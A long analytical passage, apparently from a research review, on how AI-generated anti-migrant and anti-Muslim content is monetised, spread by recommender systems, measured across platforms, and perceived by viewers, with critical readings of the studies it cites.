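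Advance UK gained little that anyone can measure. The Greens won the seat, and Advance UK came off the official register in July as its leader joined forces with Restore Britain, another far-right party. Danny Bones still had an audience in May, when organisers of Tommy Robinson's rally in London played one of his videos on screens outside Parliament.

### People paid by views

Facebook launched its present payment scheme in 2024 by merging several older ones. It covers public videos, stories, photographs and text posts. Cinque (2026), in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*, explains that Meta, Facebook's owner, chooses whom to invite, and that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025. Creators can see an approximate rate per 1,000 "qualified views", the views that Meta counts as eligible, although Meta does not disclose how it weighs watch time or engagement. Roughly:

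> payment = qualified views ÷ 1,000 × rate

Meta's formula for paying creators does not include a post's subject. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* describes a spammer who earned $431 from one picture of a train made of leaves. Meta's rules allow it to reduce payment for inflammatory posts about immigration, but researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied a network that posted little besides such content and concluded that Meta enforced the rules poorly.

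The subject still matters because it affects how many people watch. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes a commercial operation in Sri Lanka that ran 128 Facebook pages and groups for British audiences, with 1.6 million followers and members in total. More than 90% of them carried posts about migration, and nearly all of those posts were very hostile. A few sometimes posted in favour of immigration, and one page had represented a Mexican church before it switched to AI-generated anti-migrant content. The operator also ran an online academy, where he taught that political subjects go viral fastest. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes Geeth Sooriyapura, the influencer at the centre of the network, as saying that he targets "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants". DeSmog's own investigation found rage bait about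 energy policy, which suggests that the topic can easily change.

In *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed a man in Pakistan who ran a Facebook page called Britain Today. One of his videos, which drew around 400,000 views, showed a synthetic Keir Starmer in Islamic dress praising "our crazy violent Muslim immigrants". The man said his English was poor and he had not understood the posts. "I just knew that I was getting views", he said. The reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues. He had learnt the trade partly from a video tutorial. Its presenter asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news, pastes the summary into the editing program CapCut, which turns it into a video, and has ChatGPT make the thumbnail.

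Cheap production means a clip needs far fewer views to make a profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that Facebook pays 50 cents per 1,000 qualified views. A clip from a freelance editor who charges $20 needs 40,000 views to break even. A synthetic clip that costs 10 cents needs only 200, so its maker can post a hundred failures before the recommender system promotes one widely. The maker also doesn't need English, editing skill or any knowledge of British politics.

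Copying real material is also free. The Pakistani creator lifted real protest footage from X and TikTok, and some of Britain Today's posts put hostile captions on genuine videos of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan. The most popular post in the Sri Lankan network came from a real anti-migrant rally in September 2025 and had 8.3 million views. A synthetic picture of soldiers on the cliffs of Dover also did well, with 123,000 likes. Unlike copying, a generator can produce a scene that no camera recorded to fit the day's news. Sooriyapura's academy taught that AI-generated reels go viral up to ten times faster than other posts, a claim that helps to sell the course.

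Figures for earnings are rare, and most come from the people who earned the money:

| Who | Earnings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani creator of Britain Today | about $1,500 a month from one page | his own statement to reporters |
| Geeth Sooriyapura | $300,000 from a network of pages | his own claim |
| Maker of the leaf train picture | $431 from one image | earnings screen he showed on a podcast |
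| The Node Project | over £2,000 in donations | total by August 2026 |
| Denver Bamber's company | £4,000 from Advance UK | election expense return |

Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports the $300,000 figure, which is the most doubtful because Sooriyapura sells training to people who hope to earn the same. The Pakistani creator's figure is more believable. It is about ten times Pakistan's monthly minimum wage, so a sum that would tempt few people in Britain can support a full-time creator in Pakistan.

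Besides receiving direct payment, accounts that post hostile synthetic content can earn money by selling goods. In *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 11 accounts that posted racist AI videos, some showing soldiers firing on migrant boats. The accounts also offered goods such as energy drinks and air fryer liners through TikTok's shop, for a commission of up to 20%, but only three had made any sales. A separate retailer had taken almost £3,500 for T-shirts and hoodies with an anti-immigrant slogan. The trade in political merchandise is older than synthetic video. Before the 2024 American election, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) identified four companies that had paid for more than 15,000 political advertisements to sell merchandise, many of them aimed at Trump supporters. One T-shirt referred to the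 lie that Haitian migrants in Ohio were eating pets.

Other operators use Facebook to send readers to websites full of advertisements. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) traces at least 500 pages, with 2.8 million followers, that posed as American newsrooms and mixed attacks on Muslims and immigrants with celebrity gossip and death hoaxes. The evidence that the pages were run from Cambodia is good but partial. Facebook disclosed the administrators' locations for 119 pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. All eight websites with a public registration address had addresses in the same Cambodian province. A headline cut off at the right word can get readers to click without any AI, but AI makes the articles cheap to produce as well. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel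 and colleagues, 2026) tracks a foreign-run network of 340 pages that published fabricated stories for readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Europe. Canadian advertisers were unknowingly paying for some of it.

Scammers use hostile synthetic content to attract victims. Kaur (2026), in *Crypto scammers are capitalizing on anti-Muslim bigotry*, reported for CNN that researchers had noticed anti-Muslim AI slop on X in September 2026, including a picture of a Muslim family at an airport. Overseas networks were using such posts to gather an audience, then making money by steering people who shared the prejudice towards fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes.

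Some profitable content carries a stereotype but no political message. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Sexualizing Slavery in Brazil Spark Outrage and Harm*, more than 150 YouTube channels earned money from realistic videos that romanticised and sexualised slavery. The videos were in several languages and had millions of views. OECD's *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* describes creators who made money in 2026 from cartoons in which talking fruit and vegetables acted out such stereotypes. Both are entries in a database of AI incidents, where software writes the summaries from news reports, and neither gives earnings figures. The Brazil entry also claims that the videos worsened public attitudes, but it includes no measurement of attitudes. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* (2026) describes an investigation of over 100 accounts, in 34 countries,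 that posted sexual images of entirely synthetic Black women.

Human presenters can make the same profitable material. *News Influencers Cash in on The “Criminal Immigrant” Narrative* (Vo and Rabiyah, 2026) analysed TikTok accounts popular with Spanish-speaking immigrants in New York. The top account belonged to a man in a suit who reads crime stories aloud. One of his videos, about a "Middle Eastern man" accused of a sexual assault on the subway, used surveillance footage and had more than 19 million views. The same feeds included content farms that relied increasingly on AI.

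### Influence operations

People who run influence operations want to change opinions, and they may pay a contractor to do it. In 2024 Meta removed more than 500 Facebook accounts and linked them to Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm. OpenAI found that the network had used OpenAI's tools to write content, and The New York Times and Haaretz reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had funded the work. Stoic presumably earned a fee. AI let it produce posts for invented people without hiring writers who could pass for locals.

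Some operations have aimed directly to spread anti-Muslim prejudice. A panel of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs (2024) discussed one such global campaign, which the researchers Marc Owen Jones and Sohan Dsouza had uncovered across several platforms.

It is often hard to tell an influence operation from a business. In 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right*, found six pages run from Nigeria that fed divisive messages to both sides of British politics. Experts recognised methods typical of Russian operations. But the Sri Lankan pages also posted on both sides of the immigration debate, and they did it for money. The stronger sign of an influence operation was that the Nigerian pages kept returning to an anti-Ukraine line, which someone who wanted only views would have little reason to do.

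Location is also a weak clue to who runs an account and why. A BBC investigation in May 2026 found dozens of connected Facebook and Instagram accounts posting AI videos that depicted Britain as ruined by immigration and Islam. Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror (2026) gives the example of "Great British People", a page presented as based in Yorkshire but reportedly run from Sri Lanka. Its video of an elderly man crying over his pension had more than 1.3 million views. The BBC linked other accounts to Vietnam, the Maldives, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, using Facebook's location data and signs such as spelling. An account linked to Iran could belong to the Iranian state or to someone there who needs the money.

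AI has not made these networks undetectable. ISD recognised the Sri Lankan pages partly because they kept writing "fallow" for "follow". Later in 2024, DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) exposed another set of accounts, with AI-generated images and strikingly similar biographies. DFRLab could not establish whether those accounts were connected to Stoic or had simply adopted similar methods.

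## How far it spreads and how many people see it

Facebook's recommender system showed the "Great British People" video of a crying pensioner to many people who had probably never heard of the page that posted it. The size of the audience for a hostile image depends partly on how many followers its maker has, but often more on how the system responds to the first few hundred people who see it.

### How early reactions become reach

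When someone opens an app such as X, the recommender system gathers a pool of recent posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For each post it predicts how likely this person is to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top of the feed:

> score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a repost × chance of a repost) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

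In the ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in spring 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a picture of a kitten, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.2% chance of replying, the picture scores 0.087. For an AI picture of migrants storming a beach, the same user might have a 4% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 3% chance of replying. That picture scores 0.435, five times as much, although the user is less likely to like it. Angry replies counted as much as admiring ones. The code also subtracted points when a user seemed likely to block or report the author, but many people who dislike a post argue with it instead. X has since changed its system.

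Reactions from the first viewers then affect how many more people see the post. In a simple model, each batch of viewers leads to another batch R times as large. If R is below 1, a post that starts with 1,000 views ends with 1,000 ÷ (1 − R), which is 5,000 views at R = 0.8, 10,000 at 0.9 and 20,000 at 0.95. If R is above 1, the audience keeps growing until no interested people are left to reach. A post that gets reactions slightly more often can therefore reach far more people, and a few posts get most of the views.

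Researchers who have recorded real feeds find roughly what this arithmetic predicts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists audits of X in which the timeline favoured emotionally charged and toxic posts, and amplified divisive posts that users said they did not want. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American X users who installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System Technical Explainer* (2025) analyses the code that X has published and concludes that it "systematically prioritises" content that sparks outrage, as quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The code shows what the software rewards in general, but not how far a given post travelled in a given week, which also depends on trained models and user data that X has not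 released.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The algorithm raised engagement, promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some questions, such as policy priorities and the war in Ukraine, but their affective polarisation did not change significantly. The experiment ran before AI-generated pictures were common on X, and it did not separate AI-generated posts from others.

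### Do AI-made posts travel further?

The largest test, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025), uses misleading posts on X that had a Community Note other users rated helpful. The researchers used a language model to read each note and counted a post as AI-made if, according to the note, it contained AI-generated material. They compared the reach of AI-made posts with that of the rest, adjusting statistically for topic, tone, media type, and the size and age of the author's account.

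The paper has changed a good deal since its first version, which Drolsbach and Pröllochs wrote without Demirel:

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 91,452 | 82,076 |
| Share judged AI-made | 5.06% | 7.33% |
| Extra impressions for AI-made posts, after controls | about 10% | 12% |
| Extra likes for AI-made posts, after controls | about 34% | 19% |

In the latest version, accounts that posted AI-made falsehoods had 596,041 followers on average, against 881,884 for the others, and were more than a year newer. This matches the abstract's claim that AI-made falsehoods tend to come from smaller accounts. The first version's abstract made the same claim, but its averages showed more followers for the accounts posting AI-made falsehoods.

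Without any adjustment, AI-made posts in the latest version had 40% more impressions and 48% more likes. They were 7.3% of the posts, which works out to about 10% of the impressions. This raw gap is the right measure of how far AI-made falsehoods travel, but estimating what AI itself adds requires an adjustment, because AI-made posts more often carry pictures or video, and video alone was associated with 46% more reposts. The adjustment also holds constant how believable and how harmful a post looks, though these may be among the things AI changes. When the researchers added a control for whether note writers had ticked a box marked manipulated media, the adjusted gap in impressions rose from 12% to 20%. The advantage seems real, but its size depends on choices about adjustment that reasonable people could dispute.

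The study is weak evidence about posts that few people see, because the average post in it had about 2 million impressions, and a falsehood with 3,000 views will rarely attract a note that enough users rate. Notes also don't suit pictures such as the weeping cows, which make no factual claim to correct. The AI-made posts were more often entertainment (19%, against 10% of the others), and the language model rated more of them hardly believable (77%, against 62%). The researchers sorted posts by topic but not by hostility to any group, so their result concerns AI fakes in general, from invented celebrity news to invented crimes.

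A more basic problem is whether the labels are right. For the first version, human checkers looked at samples from both groups. They judged 75% of the "AI" posts to be AI-made, and 22% of the "non-AI" posts as well. The second rate applies to a much larger group, so it dominates the total:

> (5.06% × 0.75) + (94.94% × 0.22) = 3.8% + 20.9% ≈ 25%

If the checkers were right, about a quarter of the posts were AI-made, five times the published share, and about 85% of those were in the "non-AI" comparison group. If they were wrong about every post they suspected in that group, the share was about 4%. Both errors are plausible. People are poor at spotting AI images and may suspect ordinary ones. Someone correcting a false story about a stabbing may write only that it never happened, without mentioning that the picture was synthetic.

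Mislabelling also affects the comparison of reach. If it happened at random, the study compared a group that was 75% AI-made with one that was 22% AI-made, and would have detected only 53% of the true difference. A measured gap of 10% would then correspond to a true gap of about 19%. But the mislabelling probably was not random, because users are most likely to write "this is AI" under a spectacular fake that has fooled many people. The "AI" group would then contain the most successful AI posts, and the study would overstate the advantage of AI posts in general.

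The latest version has a different check, in which three trained coders chose the post in each of 100 pairs that seemed more likely to be AI-made. Their choices matched the labels 92% of the time, which is good evidence that labelled posts are more likely to be AI-made than unlabelled ones. But coders could match the labels while suspecting that many unlabelled posts were AI-made too, because they only had to choose the more artificial-looking post in each pair. So the new check is not evidence for or against the 25% figure.

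*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about virality by another method. It counts a post as viral if its reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for its month and type of media, then divides each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all the misinformation. A ratio of 1 means that a category goes viral as often as its numbers would predict. The ratio was 1.56 for AI-made images and 1.25 for AI-made videos, compared with 0.91 for real pictures with false captions and 0.97 for real videos with false captions. However, only 20 images count as viral in a month with 2,000, so two or three lucky posts can shift the ratio considerably.

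Neither method separates the effect of the picture from the effect of who posted it. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) gets closer by comparing LinkedIn posts by the same people, and finds that those written with AI received more comments and reactions. However, these posts are professional prose, and people who use AI for some posts may choose the ones they care about most. The paper also cites work on TikTok in which posts labelled as AI-made got less engagement, so any advantage may depend on viewers not knowing that AI was used.

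### Two accounts in the summer of 2024

Evidence about openly hostile images is thinner. The study that the British press and Parliament have heard most about is *Algorithms at your service* (2025), by Beatriz Lopes Buarque of the London School of Economics and her colleague Nick Lewis. They examined two X accounts with paid blue checkmarks. One belonged to a far-right British political party. The other, of unknown ownership, presented itself as a news outlet and was among the first to spread the false story about who had killed three girls in Southport. They collected by hand every post the accounts made between 4 July and 4 August 2024, with its views, likes, shares and comments. The Independent's *Fake AI images stoking anti-immigration protests outside hotels* gives the total as 622 posts.

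Their main result concerns posts that depicted racist conspiracy theories in pictures or video, such as the "great replacement", the belief that elites or migrants are deliberately replacing white Europeans. In a regression of views on likes, shares and comments, these posts had about 30% more views than predicted, which the researchers attribute to X's recommender system. The recommender may be the cause, but people also stare at shocking pictures without reacting, and a link from a newspaper can add views without adding likes. The 30% covers real footage as well as synthetic images, so it is not an estimate of what AI adds.

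The AI result comes from the anonymous account alone. In *The Weaponisation of AI* (2025), Lopes Buarque reports that 39 of its 388 posts used AI-generated images of these theories and averaged 1.14 million views. According to Lopes Buarque (2026), in *The X factor*, that was nearly three times the average for other content, and one of the 39 had 11 million views. The single post adds a lot to the mean:

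> 11,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 282,000

Without that one picture, the other 38 average about 880,000 views, still more than twice the average for the account's other posts. The picture therefore explains part of the gap but not most of it. The choice of comparison matters more. The account's other posts include plain text and news items on many subjects. They also include about 113 posts, by Lopes Buarque's count, that illustrated the same conspiracy theories with real pictures or video. Comparing the 39 AI posts with those would show whether AI or the theme made the difference.

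*The X factor* dates the picture's 11 million views to October 2024 because that is when the researchers recorded them. The last post in the sample dates from 4 August, and *How 'verified accounts' on X fuelled far-right riots in the UK* (2025) reports that the researchers read the view counts between 19 and 26 October. Every count therefore includes at least ten weeks of views from after the riots. Nobody outside X can tell how many of the 11 million views came before or during the riots, so the figure is limited evidence on whether such posts caused the violence.

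The account's size is also uncertain. One article by Lopes Buarque gives it "over 43,000" followers in August 2024, and another gives it 532,800 in October. Either one number is wrong or the account grew twelvefold in the aftermath. If it grew that fast, some of the views on its July pictures may come from people who found the account later and scrolled back.

Openly anti-Muslim synthetic images repeatedly drew a million or more views on X from an account whose owner nobody has identified. Lopes Buarque writes that her finding proves AI images can make posts more viral, but 39 pictures from one account, which she chose because it was prominent after the attack, cannot prove that. Gruzd's *Generative AI and Immigration Discourse on X* may give a broader answer about AI-made images and videos in posts about immigration. It draws on more than 150,000 Community Notes that labelled manipulated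 media between January 2023 and December 2025.

### How much of a feed is AI-made

Estimates of AI's share of social media have risen quickly, but they measure different things. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites crowdsourced data in which AI-made pictures were under 0.5% of image posts on Reddit until late 2023. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 24.7 million X posts about the American election from July to September 2024. They classed 12.33% of the images as AI-generated using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 1.37% of the posts' texts using a smaller model trained for the purpose.

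Both detectors scored 0.96 out of 1 on test sets that were half AI-made, which sounds reassuring. But real feeds contain far more human material, and so more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the image detector misses 4% of AI images and wrongly flags 4% of the others. Then, with p as the true share:

> 12.33% = 0.96p + 0.04(1 − p), so p ≈ 9%

The same calculation doesn't work for text. The text detector wrongly flagged 4% of human posts in testing. At that rate it would have flagged at least 4% of all posts, but it flagged 1.37%. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on real posts than on the test, though false alarms could still make up most of the posts it flagged. The image test was also rather easy, because its AI examples came largely from a DALL-E forum and Midjourney's website, and its real ones from an old collection of web pictures. Political memes, with their collages and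 pasted captions, are harder to classify.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. AI imagery appeared in about 25% of TikTok's top results and 4.9% of Instagram's, and more than 80% of it looked photorealistic. These figures depend on the search terms used.

A widely quoted 2026 figure comes from Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, reports that 59% of the videos TikTok recommended to a fresh account were AI slop. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, attributes the 59% to a study of 10,742 videos, but those were a separate sample from 20 popular categories. PCWPlus' *A TikTok nagyrészt AI szemetet lapátol az új felhasználók elé* explains that the new-user test covered the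 first 500 videos shown to a single account. That is a decent number of videos, but one account may not represent what other users see. A recommender system with no information about a user relies on what holds other people's attention, and it may show much less slop to someone who has spent a year watching football.

*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports the largest count. GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, scanned 43 million social media posts between mid-July and early December 2026 and flagged over 18% of them as AI, including 42% of those on LinkedIn. The sample consists of posts the company's tool happened to scan, so the overall share depends on the mix of platforms. If a quarter of the posts came from LinkedIn, for example, the share everywhere else would be only about 10%. Detectors also flag some human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the detector's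 raw estimate for pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed, was substantially higher than the statistically corrected estimate.

| Where | When | What was counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (*Machines in the Crowd?*) | to late 2023 | image posts | under 0.5% |
| X (Chen and colleagues) | July to September 2024 | images in posts on the US election | 12%, or about 9% after a rough correction |
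| Instagram (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*) | published 2025 | top search results in three countries | about 5% |
| TikTok (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*) | published 2025 | top search results in three countries | about 25% |
| TikTok (Southern) | published June 2026 | first 500 videos on one new account | 59% |
| Several platforms (Cui) | July to December 2026 | posts that GPTZero's tool scanned | over 18% |

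The rows do not show a trend, because no two count the same thing on the same platform. Together they suggest that AI-made posts are no longer rare, but they do not support a single figure for a typical feed.

None of them measures what share of AI-made posts attack a group either, which is needed to estimate how many such posts people see. In a hypothetical example, a person sees 200 posts a day, of which 36 (18%) are AI-made. If one in 500 AI-made posts is hostile to a minority, the person sees about two hostile ones a month. If one in 50 is, they see more than twenty. Nobody has published the actual share, so it is unclear whether exposure is trivial or steady.

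### Who sees the hostile part

Some people may also see far more than the average of two a month. Before generative AI, Grinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to American voters and estimated what appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the people accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources, and 0.1% for nearly 80% of the sharing. Chen and colleagues found that the sharing of AI images was similarly concentrated. Only about 3% of the users in their collection had posted any AI image, and 10% of the image spreaders accounted for 80% of the AI images. The most influential spreaders were more likely to lean right, to pay for X's subscription and to behave like automated accounts.

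Even when a few accounts do most of the sharing, many people may see the posts, because a recommender system can show one account's picture to millions of strangers. If viewing were also concentrated, with a tenth of users seeing 80% of hostile AI posts, those users would see about 17 a month in the invented example, and everyone else would see about one every two months. Researchers looking for effects on attitudes would do well to study that tenth, but those are also the people most likely to have held hostile views already.

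Surveys are a poor way to measure how many people have seen deepfakes. Sippy and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,403 adults in the United Kingdom. On average, 15% reported having seen harmful deepfakes, a category that included pornography, scams, and religious or health propaganda. Half said they had seen deepfakes of celebrities, and 34% said they had seen deepfakes of politicians. But when the researchers named some of the best-known political deepfakes in Britain, only 5.7% recalled seeing them. Some of the 34% were probably remembering a news report about deepfakes, a satirical clip, or a real video they had distrusted. Surveys also miss people who mistook a fake for a real image. This undercount grows as fakes become more realistic, so a survey could show exposure falling while it was actually rising.

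View counts do not depend on people's memory, but they have other problems. X counts a view when a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, and the same person can add several. Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short each time the clip starts to play or replays, however soon the user swipes away. View counts from different platforms are therefore not directly comparable. Counts can also be too low, because when other accounts download an image and post it again, each copy starts from zero, and copies forwarded on WhatsApp or shown on television are not included in any count.

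The same number of views can also come from different audiences. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that accounts spreading hatred and falsehoods after the Southport attack drew millions of views a day on X. Three million daily views might come from three million people who each saw one post, or from 100,000 devoted followers who each saw thirty. Hostile material is reaching the general public in the first case and people who sought it out in the second. Even the second can be dangerous if some of those people are willing to riot.

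### The sceptics on reach

Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument from demand predicts the second pattern. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak and colleagues (2024) make a related case from behavioural data. They conclude that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated among a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it, and that public debate exaggerates the role of algorithms. They still want platforms to answer for what happens among the people most exposed, and more research outside the United States and Europe.

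AI's share of posts has grown since Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections. But even if every row of the table above is accurate, synthetic posts may mostly be replacing others that were just as hostile or just as harmless.

The weak point in this case is how earlier researchers measured exposure. Grinberg and colleagues, like many who followed them, counted links to websites on a list of unreliable publishers. A synthetic picture uploaded straight to Facebook contains no link, so such a count would mostly miss the Sri Lankan pages and Danny Bones. Low exposure to fake news sites in 2016 or 2020 is therefore poor evidence about exposure to hostile pictures in 2026, though it is decent evidence that most people do not go looking for such things.

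During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no political effects. In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on had political effects, but switching it off had no comparable effect. They explain that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off. If that is right, experiments that only remove the algorithm will miss its lasting influence on which accounts people follow, and some of what looks like demand may be the product of earlier recommendations. This is one experiment on one platform, and Facebook may differ.

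To settle the matter, we would need to know what share of hostile AI posts reaches people who do not follow hostile accounts, and whether those people see more hostility in total than they did in, say, 2022. If both numbers have stayed low, the sceptics are right about reach, whatever AI's share of the feed. A rise in either would seriously weaken the argument from demand. The platforms could calculate both, since they log what they show each user.

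### What researchers are allowed to see

Outside researchers mostly work with partial data. Until 2023, academics could collect Twitter posts cheaply and in bulk through the company's programming interface (API). Then Twitter (now X) closed the old version and began to charge high prices. Chen and colleagues used a tool that estimates whether an account is automated. Because the tool needed the old API, they could score only accounts created before May 2023, which leaves out any bot set up for the 2024 election itself. Drolsbach and colleagues wanted to know the political leanings of people who posted AI fakes, but X's restrictions meant they could calculate them for only 27,985 posts, about a third of the total. Lopes Buarque and Lewis typed search terms into X and copied the figures out by hand, which is one reason their study covers only two accounts.

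Facebook matters more for the commercial pages. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool journalists and academics used to follow popular posts there. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved researchers at universities and non-profit organisations but not to most newsrooms.

Researchers can collect data from users instead of relying on the platforms, as they did with the 715 volunteers who used a browser extension. The extension records what appeared on the screen, which is better than any view count. But volunteers for a study of X are unlikely to include many members of the hostile fringe, and a desktop browser extension does not record what people see in the phone app, where they do most of their scrolling.

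The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers studying systemic risks a right to request internal data from the largest platforms. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Two months later the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A researcher with a successful request could, in principle, learn which users X or Facebook had shown a given set of posts, how often, and whether those users followed the accounts that made them. The researcher would still have to identify which posts were AI-made, using detectors and human checkers that make errors like those in the studies above.

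## Whether people believe it, and whether labels help

A platform's logs record whether a video appeared on someone's screen, but not whether that person believed it. In late October 2025, AI-made videos about food aid in the United States fooled a national news organisation, and at least one person kept promoting a clip after recognising it as fake. A government shutdown had disrupted payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. According to KFF, an American health policy organisation, most of the videos showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits. Several drew millions of views within days, although many had obvious flaws, such as sound that did not match the picture.

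Lead Stories (2025), a fact-checking site, examined a clip in which a woman tells a reporter in Atlanta that she sells about $2,000 of her monthly food stamps for cash. The channel that first posted it was open about its videos being invented, and its profile called it "the channel of possibilities". Other users copied the clip to other platforms without an AI disclaimer.

On Friday 31 October, Fox News published an online story that treated several such clips as genuine interviews, under the headline "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown". The radio station WJBC (2025) reported that after a backlash, Fox changed the headline to one about AI videos going viral and admitted in a note that some of the clips "appear to have been generated by AI". The technology blog Techdirt pointed out that the rewritten story kept the original web address and time of publication.

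Fox's mistake is a case of deception. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) describes a case of illustration, in which a user recognized that a video they had shared was fake but still urged others to share it because it fitted their views about SNAP fraud. Axios also found commenters turning against SNAP as a whole, though some may have opposed it already.

### Telling synthetic from real

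Most people are only somewhat better than chance at recognising synthetic video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real footage, and half were generated by OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. As a group, they had predicted their accuracy well, expecting about 62% before they started. But they overestimated how well they would do compared with other people, on average placing themselves about 13 places too high in a ranking of 100 Americans.

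People who were overconfident in their verdicts were also more willing to share the clips with family and friends. This is a correlation, and the measure of overconfidence also rises when someone simply does badly on the test, so the finding does not show that confidence makes people share.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that recognition depends heavily on how the video was made. Their 87 participants recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from text alone. They also took 36% of the genuine clips for AI, so a Veo clip aroused suspicion only slightly more often than real footage did. In a test with equal numbers of Veo clips and real ones, they would have scored:

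> (43% + 64%) ÷ 2 ≈ 54%

The test included only six Veo clips, and the designers had picked the best of several attempts, as anyone making propaganda can do. On average, participants called slightly more than half of all the clips real, which does not support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that people lean towards assuming that videos are synthetic. The conclusion does fit natural scenery, where participants recognised only 48% of the genuine clips as real.

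*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a test on material closer to the news. Reviewers judged 16,038 generated videos and 1,812 real ones, with three reviewers for each video. They recognised 60.3% of the generated videos and wrongly called 22.8% of the real ones generated. The second error matters more than it seems, because most videos of real crises are probably still genuine. If 10 in every 100 were synthetic, reviewers with these error rates would flag:

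> 10 × 0.603 ≈ 6 synthetic videos, and 90 × 0.228 ≈ 21 real ones

More than three quarters of the videos they distrusted would be real.

People's accuracy at telling AI-generated still images from real ones ranges from near chance to fairly good. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people classify images in an online game, and they got 54% right, but he had chosen difficult Midjourney images. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People in that study recognised 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real photographs, according to a reanalysis in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). The gap between 54% and 85% probably reflects the choice of images more than any difference between the two groups.

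In all these tests, people knew that some of the material might be fake and were looking for signs of it. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such prompt and will probably miss more fakes, but they do have clues that most of the tests removed, such as the account's name, the replies and sometimes a Community Note. Most of the tests also used generators from 2025 or earlier, and people may do worse with newer ones.

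### Believing and sharing

Someone can fail to notice that a picture is synthetic and still reject the story attached to it, so experiments on belief test whether people accept the claim itself. The largest recent one, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026), surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. The researchers collected true and false stories about the war in Ukraine, each with a picture. They gave the headlines to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote its own version of each item and generated a new picture. Each respondent saw eight items, two of each kind (true or false, original or AI-generated), without being told where they came from. No one saw both versions of the same story.

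| Items | Respondents who rated them mostly or completely real | Respondents willing to share them |
|---|---|---|
| True | 57% | 34% |
| False | 34% | 26% |
| AI-made (true and false) | 47% | 31% |
| Human-made (true and false) | 44% | 29% |

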